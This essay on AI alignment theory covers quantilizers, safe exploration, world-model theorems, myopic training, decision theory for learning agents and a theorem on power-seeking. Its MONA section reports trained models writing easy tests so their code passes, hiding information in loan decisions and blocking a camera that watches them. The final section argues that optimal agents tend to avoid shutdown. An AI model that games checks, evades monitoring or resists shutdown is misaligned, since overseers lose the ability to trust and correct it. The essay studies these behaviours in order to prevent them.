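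### Quantilizers

Another way to protect against a faulty reward is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together have probability q under D (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks one of those at random in proportion to D.

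Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind the safety guarantee. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. The expected cost is then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a),

or at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. Nobody has to know what the cost is. If people trading shares would crash the market once in a million trades by accident, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose one trade from the same distribution would do so at most once in 100,000, even if its utility function ignored crashes.

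The guarantee depends on hidden costs never being negative. If actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, the base distribution may have an acceptable average only because benefits offset harms, and the top tenth may contain mostly harmful actions. Carey proves that only pure imitation (q = 1) then has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general autonomous task should be modeled with such benefits, because ordinary actions can have large effects much later.

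Even when costs are never negative, the bound applies to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three risky acts in a row, and the base policy takes a risky act with probability 0.1 at each step, so it causes a disaster with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If an agent quantilizes over three-step plans with q = 0.1, the bound applies to the choice of plan, so the probability of disaster is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01.

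The result can be very different if the agent quantilizes separately at each step. If the risky act has the highest estimated utility every time, it makes up exactly the top tenth, so the agent takes it with probability 1 at every step and disaster is certain. Each step stays within the bound by raising the act's probability by a factor of 10, but over three steps these factors multiply to 1,000.

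Using a larger q at each step would restore the guarantee. To keep the total factor at 10, q has to be at least 0.46 over three steps and about 0.98 over 100 steps, and a q of 0.98 is close to simple imitation. As in the experiments with the silent teacher, the total divergence from the base model matters more than the average per step. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges from its base by 2.3 nats each time it chooses.

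According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor didn't claim that the one-choice guarantee covers repeated choices.

Repeating the choice does not weaken the bound if damage adds up across steps and no act changes the later situations. If each risky act does one unit of damage on its own, the base policy does 0.3 units on average over three steps and the stepwise quantilizer does at most 3, so the factor is still 10. The proof applies the one-choice bound at each step and sums the results. A version for MDPs lets the agent visit each state at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. The same proof then covers any hidden damage that depends on the states visited.

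Carey's experiments treated the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single action. In three simulated tasks, Carey compared quantilizers with agents that optimized the faulty reward and agents that imitated all the recorded episodes. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring episodes. The optimizers exploited the faulty reward in every task and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the agent that imitated all the recordings in a hopping-robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited number of recordings.

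### Trying everything

In a bandit problem, an agent can find the best lever by trying each one often enough. With 10 levers and rewards between 0 and 1, trying each lever 100 times loses at most 1,000 units of reward, and the average loss per pull goes to zero as the agent keeps playing. This assumes that every lever remains available after a bad pull.

In an MDP, one trial can prevent all later ones. If each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trials and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. The bandit calculation would count the agent's destruction as a single bad reward.

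Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents whose value is guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment, including random ones. Under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. However much the agent has seen, some environment that fits its history gives a large reward for something it hasn't tried. To succeed there, the agent has to keep trying things, so it will eventually try something fatal in the real environment if such a thing exists.

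Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that the usual assumption that mistakes are recoverable may have misled researchers about how to explore safely. They propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its guarantee is weaker: its performance will at least approach the mentor's. AIXI explores only when it expects this to increase its reward, which avoids the danger of exploring but can also keep it from reaching the optimum.

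### What long plans reveal about an agent's knowledge

Some conclusions hold for sequences of choices but not for single choices. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state).

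Their environments have finitely many states, fixed probabilities and no dead ends, so the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and it achieves each with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Theorem 1 says that anyone who can query the policy can recover every P with an error of at most

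√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = ½ and a perfect agent with n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs about twice as many subgoals for the same accuracy. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. For P = 0.01 and a perfect agent with n = 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, which is twice the probability.

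The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 35% of the time. The agent must try the action 20 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the state will follow at most k times or that it will follow more than k times. With k = 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 58% chance of success. With k = 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 60% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches goals between k = 6 and k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 35%.

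Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error. The error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals, and it fell at roughly the rate in the theorem.

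Theorem 2 shows that none of this extends to myopic agents. A policy that is optimal for every goal the agent must reach in the next step can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. If actions make no difference in a world, every policy is optimal there for immediate goals, whatever the transition probabilities are, so any policy we observe is consistent with any value of P.

Both theorems are easy to overstate. Theorem 1 shows that the policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. Theorem 2 shows that a myopic agent doesn't need a world model, but such an agent may still have one. For example, a language model trained to give good immediate answers has already learned a lot about the world from predicting text.

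### Extending the theorem to hidden states and random choices

Richens and colleagues left open whether their result holds when the agent can't see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that it carries over to that case and to agents that choose at random.

Randomness is a problem because an agent that flips a coin between two bets reveals nothing about P, yet still achieves at least half the best success rate. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below ½. The agent must then favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough, and the point where its preference changes gives an estimate of P. This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's. For P = ½, δ = 0.2 and goals of 101 steps, the largest possible error rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

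A different step of the original proof fails when states are hidden. That step relies on a policy that goes to the relevant state and tries the action there, which an agent can't do if it doesn't know which state it is in. Cifuentes instead uses a policy that wanders at random. In an environment without dead ends, a wandering agent eventually tries every action in every state as often as required, so the best achievable probabilities stay the same and the rest of the proof still holds.

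Cifuentes points out that the result is stranger than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities. The proof also assumes there is no deadline, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. But Cifuentes identifies the step that failed and what replaced it, so a reader can tell which other settings the extension covers.

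### Training for immediate results

Training a myopic agent, with γ = 0, may not prevent any problems caused by planning ahead, because the training process around the agent may not be myopic.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommender changes what its users like. Their basic test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays with its future self. Suppose that at each step the agent can either grab, which adds 1 to its reward now but subtracts 2 at the next step, or wait, which changes nothing. A myopic agent should always grab, even though always grabbing averages −1 per step in the long run and always waiting averages 0.

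Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained with γ = 0 could still learn to wait when an outer loop of population-based training was added. This loop runs many learners in parallel and replaces those that score badly over a period with copies of those that score well. An agent that waits scores better over the whole period, so the loop keeps it. In a simulated recommender system, the same kind of loop led to larger changes in the users. As a remedy, they moved the learners between environments so that none benefited from the consequences of its own earlier actions.

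Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately make an agent myopic in *MONA* (2025), which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent maximizes only the reward for its current step, but this reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent gets no reward for later results that the overseer didn't expect.

In one of three experiments with MONA, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, because the program could then pass them more easily. MONA removes this incentive. Suppose an overseer scores easy tests 0.3 and thorough tests 0.6, and the program then earns 1 with easy tests and 0.5 with thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because it adds the two rewards, giving 1.3 for easy tests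 and 1.1 for thorough ones. MONA judges the tests by the overseer's score alone, so it favours thorough tests even if the overseer doesn't know about the trick.

The other two experiments involved a model that could pass on hidden information in a loan decision and a simulated robot that could block a camera watching it. In all three experiments, ordinary training produced the multi-step trick and MONA prevented it.

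Under MONA, as in the three-state example, the agent's reward is a judgment of long-run prospects. MONA avoids the problem in that example because the agent never adds these judgments up. However, the agent can't discover a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its first steps as promising. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that increase the reward within a single step.

### A whole response as one action

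Developers of chat assistants have often trained them in a similar way without calling it myopia. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and several other assistants trained the model to maximize a learned score for its next response. This treats a conversation as a series of bandit problems, even though each response affects what the user says next.

Suppose a user asks for help with an ambiguous problem. A clarifying question scores 0.2 now and leads to an answer that scores 1, while a guess scores 0.6 now and leads to a follow-up that scores 0.3. A model trained only on immediate satisfaction learns to guess, even though asking has the higher total over the two turns (1.2 versus 0.9).

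Knox and colleagues argue that the method is sound if people rate a response by how well it serves the rest of the conversation. The learned score is then an advantage rather than a reward, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct for any discount factor. They consider this the more plausible account of how people judge. Rating this way requires people to foresee where a conversation will lead, which is easier for a clarifying question than for advice that slowly makes a user dependent on the assistant.

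How much a myopic objective rules out also depends on what counts as one action. A model writes a response one token at a time, but the training methods that Knox and colleagues describe give a single reward at the end, so the model can learn to make early parts of a response serve later ones. If the programming model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment wrote its tests and its program in one response for a single reward, the comparison would again be 1.3 against 1.1 in favor of the easy tests.

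## When do conclusions about causal and evidential decision theory carry over to other settings?

Philosophers have mostly compared causal and evidential decision theory on single choices by an agent that already knows the odds. AI researchers apply their conclusions to agents that act many times, learn by trial and error or can inspect their own code. Some of the conclusions change for these agents, often because "the choice" can mean either one act or a whole policy.

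### Two formulas that differ in one factor

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that takes an action a and receives an outcome e with utility u(e). The world also has a hidden state s, which the agent can't see and which may influence both the action and the outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the action with the highest

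Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a) · u(e),

where the sum runs over all states and outcomes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it picks the action with the highest

Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s) · u(e).

EDT and CDT differ only in the middle factor. An EDT agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on its own action, using P(s | a), while a CDT agent keeps P(s). The CDT agent is like someone who pushes a barometer's needle and so learns nothing about the weather from its new position. The model in the prize-and-frog example became certain of success because it used P(s | a) where P(s) was correct.

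The two formulas give every action the same value if P(s | a) = P(s) throughout, meaning that the action carries no information about the hidden state. They also agree if the hidden state makes no difference to the outcome. Otherwise, let U(s, a) be the expected utility of action a in state s. EDT's value for the action then exceeds CDT's by

Σ [P(s | a) − P(s)] · U(s, a),

summed over the states. The advice differs only if this gap varies enough between actions to change their ranking.

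### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

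Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Choice | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box is full. A CDT agent takes both because the contents are already settled, so the second box adds $1,000 however likely the agent initially thought it was that the other box is full. EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the predictor flips a coin, the choice isn't evidence about the contents, and both theories favour taking both boxes.

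Of 931 respondents to a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favoured taking one. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are common, because employers predict whether employees are trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend. Even a slightly informative prediction can matter when the stakes are high. A predictor might be much more accurate about an AI system if it can read the source code.

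### The kitten and the urge

The standard objection to EDT is the smoking lesion. Suppose a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often, so an agent following EDT won't smoke, even though not smoking wouldn't prevent cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts attracted to cats, because smoking does cause cancer in reality.

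In their version, half of all people carry the parasite. Carriers pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and other people with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. Someone who pets the kitten has an 80% chance of being a carrier, so EDT gives petting a value of

0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7,

and abstaining a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. CDT keeps the chance of infection at 50% in both cases, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for abstaining. CDT seems right here, because petting leaves the agent 1 better off whatever its health. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how well its followers do. By that standard, people should pet the kitten and should also take one box in Newcomb's problem, so each theory fails once.

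The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with the tickle defence. A parasite can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent can notice those. In the simplest version, the agent feels an urge, or "tickle", before acting. Suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of other people feel an urge to pet the kitten. Seven in eight people with the urge pet it, and so do one in eight people without the urge. Overall, 80% of carriers and 20% of other people then pet the kitten, as in the original example.

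An agent that notices the urge should put its chance of infection at 90% whether or not it then pets, because the act gives no further evidence of infection. EDT therefore assigns −8 to petting and −9 to abstaining. For an agent without the urge, the values are 0 for petting and −1 for abstaining. EDT recommends petting in both cases, as CDT does.

The defence works only if the agent knows its own urges accurately. With these payoffs, it has to read them correctly about 98% of the time. If it misreads its urge at random one time in twenty, the act is again evidence about the parasite, and EDT again advises against petting. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, objected that a theory of rational choice should also advise people who lack such self-knowledge.

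In a related argument, Abram Demski says that an agent that knows it follows CDT can predict that it will pet the kitten whether or not it has the parasite, so it can't believe that its own petting is a sign of infection. If everyone follows CDT, the statistics in the story are false, and if only this agent does, they don't apply to it. So nobody can truthfully put the problem to a CDT agent that understands itself. Demski thinks it unfair to give an agent a false description of its situation and then blame its decision theory for the result. In reply to Lewis, Demski argues that even an agent that can't introspect should learn about its own behaviour over time, which is enough for the tickle defence.

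One commenter replied that the original problem feels somewhat well defined, because the correlation is imperfect and a person with a strong urge may still be able to resist it. Complete self-knowledge also creates a difficulty for EDT. If an agent is certain not to perform an act, EDT can't evaluate that act, because doing so would require conditioning on an event of probability zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

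The verdict against EDT therefore holds for an agent whose act reveals something that it couldn't otherwise know. Extending it to an agent that understands its own motives would be a transfer error. But the tickle defence is limited too. Eells argued in 1981 that EDT and CDT always lead to the same behaviour, according to Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019). Oesterheld disagrees, citing the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. The defence could fail in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor has run a copy of the agent's program, it has information about the choice that the agent doesn't have until it finishes deciding, so noticing an urge beforehand wouldn't make the choice uninformative.

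### From one choice to many

To extend EDT to a sequence of choices, we have to decide what the agent should treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural answers. Given a history h, the agent can predict the next outcome from its next action alone, using P(e | h, a), or from its whole future policy π, using P(e | h, π). Joint AIXI, for example, conditions on its latest action.

CDT has only one natural extension, P(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) means setting the action from outside. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting all later actions as well does not change this probability. Later actions come too late to affect the next outcome, and because they are interventions, they give no evidence about the hidden state. Actions the agent has already taken still count as evidence in all three theories.

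Everitt and colleagues add a doctor to the kitten problem to separate the two versions of EDT. The agent can first pay the doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If it skips the doctor, a healthy agent meets a kitten, while a carrier falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten and falls ill afterwards. Illness reduces the agent's payoff by 10, and the probabilities of petting are the same as before.

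Consider the plan "skip the doctor and leave any kitten alone". An agent that conditions only on its next action expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of being infected falls to 1 in 21. The plan is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3,

which is worse than paying 4, so the agent sees the doctor.

An agent that conditions on its whole policy already counts "I would leave a kitten alone" as evidence of good health. In the model, this lowers its chance of falling ill at once to 10/31 (about 32%). The plan is now worth about −3.5, so the agent skips the doctor.

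This result depends on whether an agent that falls ill at once still makes a second choice, a detail that couldn't matter in a problem with only one choice. In the model it does, and each option has probability ½, although nothing depends on which it takes. A policy specifies that choice too, so conditioning on the policy rules out half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. If the game ended with the illness, all of those histories would fit the policy, because the agent would never face the choice about the kitten. The chance of falling ill at once would then be 20/41, the plan would be worth −5.1, and this agent would see the doctor too.

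Even whether an EDT agent takes one box depends on whether it chooses before or after seeing what is in the opaque box. Suppose the agent may look inside first. Once it has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes whatever it sees. An EDT agent that foresees this expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it declines to look even though looking is free. This holds for both versions of EDT, because Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still want to follow at each later step. A CDT agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes anyway.

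CDT agents can also end up taking one box. In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract makes taking one box the better choice, and the predictor knows this. A CDT agent signs because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. An EDT agent doesn't sign, since it already expects $990,000 without the contract.

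CDT's recommendation also depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. In the original problem, the contents of the opaque box are a hidden state. We could instead treat them as chance, so that taking one box leads to $1 million 99% of the time. All observable probabilities stay the same, and so does EDT's recommendation, but CDT now recommends taking one box. Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT and the next-action version of EDT always agree if there is only one possible hidden state. They know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

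### Are reinforcement learners CDT or EDT agents?

Reinforcement learners don't need to use either formula, because they can learn from experience which choices earn more reward. Cole Wyeth nonetheless groups all of reinforcement learning with CDT, while several studies have found learners that settle on the choice EDT recommends. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, help explain how learners can end up matching either theory.

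Some environments respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, a self-driving car might decide at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, while other drivers can't tell which. Its records may show better results on the careful days. But if the car always drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut it off more often, and the records from the random days would then no longer show what careful driving leads to.

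A value-based learner estimates the value of each action and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 if full and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 5 + 10p, so both boxes look better by 5 at every value of p. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

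p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The learner instead moves towards always taking both, and its reward falls towards 5, half of what it could have had.

Bell and colleagues consider learners whose value estimates become accurate for every action and who eventually almost always take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that any policy such a learner converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that its actions are the best ones for an agent that follows it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. The learner has to keep exploring to get accurate estimates for every action. If it stops too early, it can settle on one box because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

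This result reverses with a different predictor, so it does not show that value-based learners are CDT agents in general. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, even if the agent tries to randomize. Bell and colleagues point out that this setup is an ordinary MDP. With the original payoffs and 99% accuracy, taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000, so a standard learner ends up taking one box.

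The learner's design also affects what it chooses. A learner that assigns values to whole policies instead of actions can discover that 5 + 5p is highest at p = 1, and so take one box in Bell and colleagues' version too. "CDT agent" and "EDT agent" therefore describe how a particular learner behaves in a particular environment.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The reward is 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. If the agent stays with probability d, the average reward is 10(1 − d) in Damascus and 10d in Aleppo. Only d = ½ is ratifiable, and it is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

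An ε-greedy learner can't converge to this policy. It takes the action with the higher estimated reward except in random trials, which become rarer over time, so it never divides its choices evenly. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Aleppo gives a higher reward, and after it switches to Aleppo, Damascus does.

A softmax learner chooses better-rated actions more often but still sometimes chooses the others, so it can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues simulated a version where dying in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy in that version, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to flee two thirds of the time. The softmax learner reliably learned this policy if its choices became greedier slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never converge. That problem has a ratifiable policy, as does any problem where outcomes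 change continuously with the policy, so the existence of a ratifiable policy doesn't guarantee that a learner will reach it.

### When an overseer keeps the score

Oesterheld shows that when an agent learns from scores given by an overseer, its behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. He considers Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time and an agent that wants the highest score.

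If the overseer sees how much money the agent receives and scores the agent on that amount, the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. A CDT agent expects a higher score from taking both boxes, and an EDT agent expects a higher score from taking one.

Now suppose the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the money. An overseer using EDT's formula scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. An overseer using CDT's formula and starting from even odds scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent knows how the overseer calculates the score, and the score depends only on the agent's action. CDT and EDT agents therefore make the same choice, and the overseer's theory determines which one.

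After the agent has taken one box, the box is probably full under both CDT and EDT, so the most accurate estimate of the agent's winnings is $900,000. But if the overseer always gives the most accurate estimate, the agent will take one box, which an overseer who believes in CDT considers irrational. To make the agent take both, this overseer has to give scores that misstate the agent's expected winnings.

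Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer should have it score actions before it sees their results, although this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. MONA's overseer similarly judges how useful a step will be without waiting for later results. Oesterheld's proof covers a single choice by an agent that has already formed its beliefs, so extending it to a system that learns over many steps would need a further argument. If the overseer uses both the action and its results, designers have to consider both decision theories.

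### An agent that compares policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it picks the policy that does best in the worst case over that set.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. A predictor with accuracy α knows the probability p that the agent takes one box. The agent's expected reward is

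10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 20α − 11, so taking one box is better whenever α is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better option above and below this threshold.

It didn't have to learn anything to do so, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The environment was fully known, so the worst-case rule had no uncertainty to act on. Any agent that compared policies by this expected reward would have made the same choices.

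The agent did learn in another experiment, but there the rewards didn't respond to its policy. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and another did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that thought only 1% were fell short of the best policy by a median of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior each had a median shortfall of about 10. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it fall short by about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Together, these experiments show that the agent can plan when a known environment responds to its policy and can learn when the environment doesn't respond, but they don't show that it can learn in an environment that responds to its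 policy.

### Theories of action, policy and agent design

Wyeth thinks much of the dispute between decision theories comes from mixing up three questions. In action theory, where he places CDT and AIXI, the question is which act is best for an agent that affects the world only through its acts. In policy theory, it is which policy is best if the environment can also respond to the policy itself, as in Newcomb's problem. In agent theory, it is which machine would be best to build, given that the machine is part of the world and has limited computing power.

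Wyeth sees one of EDT's two sequential versions as closer to an action theory and the other as closer to a policy theory. He therefore considers it silly to argue about whether CDT or EDT is better without saying which simplifications are being made. He also doubts that policy theory's assumptions are realistic, and asks why an environment should be able to see an agent's policy but not its program.

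In Wyeth's treatment of Newcomb's problem, whether a CDT agent should take one box depends partly on how the predictor works. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent may be the simulation. Suppose the agent thinks this has a 50% chance of being true and cares about the real agent's winnings. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put $1 million in the real box, while taking both has a 50% chance of gaining $1,000, so even a CDT agent should take one box. This argument fails if the predictor reads the agent's brain without simulating it, and Wyeth would then take both boxes if he were sure that he wasn't in a simulation. But he would design an agent to take one box if it was going to live among many such predictors.

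The dispute centres on two newer theories. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Wyeth is fairly convinced that FDT is correct where it applies. But he thinks that it outperforms CDT only in a narrow range of problems, and that it is hard to work out how one complex system's decisions depend on another's.

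Demski defends UDT with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small box after seeing that the large one is empty. If the agent sees an empty large box, CDT and EDT both recommend taking the small box, since the $1,000 in it is better than nothing. UDT recommends leaving it, because an agent with that policy finds the large box full.

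Wyeth's division suggests a compromise in which CDT and EDT are right about the best act and UDT about the best policy. Demski rejects this, arguing that a decision problem should specify what happens to any decision procedure placed in it, including what a predictor learns by asking the procedure about situations that may never arise. Demski says we should then judge the procedure by its average result, and by that measure agents that would leave the small box do better. Demski also argues that an agent's decisions at different times should serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another.

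This dispute wouldn't arise in an ordinary MDP, where each action of an optimal policy is also the best action for an agent that follows it. Bell and colleagues show that this isn't true in their version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that always takes one box receives 10, the highest average possible, but it would receive 15 if it took both boxes while its policy stayed the same. So when the environment responds to the policy, an act isn't necessarily best just because the best policy chooses it. Anyone who concludes that it is best needs a separate argument, such as Demski's claim about common purpose.

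Demski acknowledges that UDT has a drawback. An agent using it compares policies from a point before any observation, so it needs a prior for that point, and the decision problem doesn't supply one. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs only those beliefs and causal information. Defenders of UDT still have to say what the prior should contain, including which mathematical facts to treat as already known.

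## Do theorems about optimal policies describe trained systems?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid shutdown. This is the best-known result about optimal policies that people have applied to trained ones.

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals. Critics including Yann LeCun had answered that this projected human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues found a reason for power-seeking that doesn't depend on instinct. An agent usually has more ways to do well if it stays active.

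### Power as average success

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for the state itself, V*(s) is the state's value under an optimal policy, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent can't control the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

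Suppose a robot can enter an off state, where it remains forever, or a hall that leads to a kitchen or a library, where it also remains forever. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the off state, the robot collects one random reward forever, which averages ½, so the off state has a power of ½. From the hall, it can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages ⅔, so the hall has a power of ⅔.

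Going to the hall therefore seeks power, but it isn't always optimal. Switching off is better if the off state's reward is higher than

(1 − γ) × hall reward + γ × better room's reward,

which happens with probability ½ − γ/6. A myopic robot, with γ = 0, is as likely to prefer the off state as the hall. As γ approaches 1, the chance that switching off is optimal falls to ⅓.

### What "most" means

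These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the off state ever had a reward, it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to get a result that holds for any distribution.

If γ is close enough to 1, only the places where the robot can end up matter. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the off state, the kitchen and the library. Switching off is optimal in the two that give the off state 10, and going to the hall is optimal in the other four.

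The proof doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If switching off is strictly the best choice, swapping the off state's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen the best place to end up, so the new arrangement favours the hall. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour the hall as favour switching off. "Most" in the theorem therefore means at least half of the rearrangements of each reward function, not counting ties.

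The version of the theorem that covers shutdown assumes an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future and so ignores rewards along the way. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost, the game ends in one fixed state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most ways of assigning rewards to those endings make avoiding the ghost optimal.

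The same result implies that optimal robots tend not to idle forever at the centre of a room, since the centre is also only one of many places to rest. Shutdown differs because the robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else.

The theorem's count of reward functions does not depend on which ones people would choose. A function that rewards only the off state is in the minority, but that is no reason to think a developer is unlikely to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. They also describe an environment where gaining power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average, which a few goals with a lot to gain can raise. They had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

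### From useful to pursued

Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, but left proving this to future work. They noted that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. Anyone who applies the theorem to a trained system also has to assume that the system pursues something like a reward function, and that training is not biased towards the minority of reward functions that are exceptions to the theorem.

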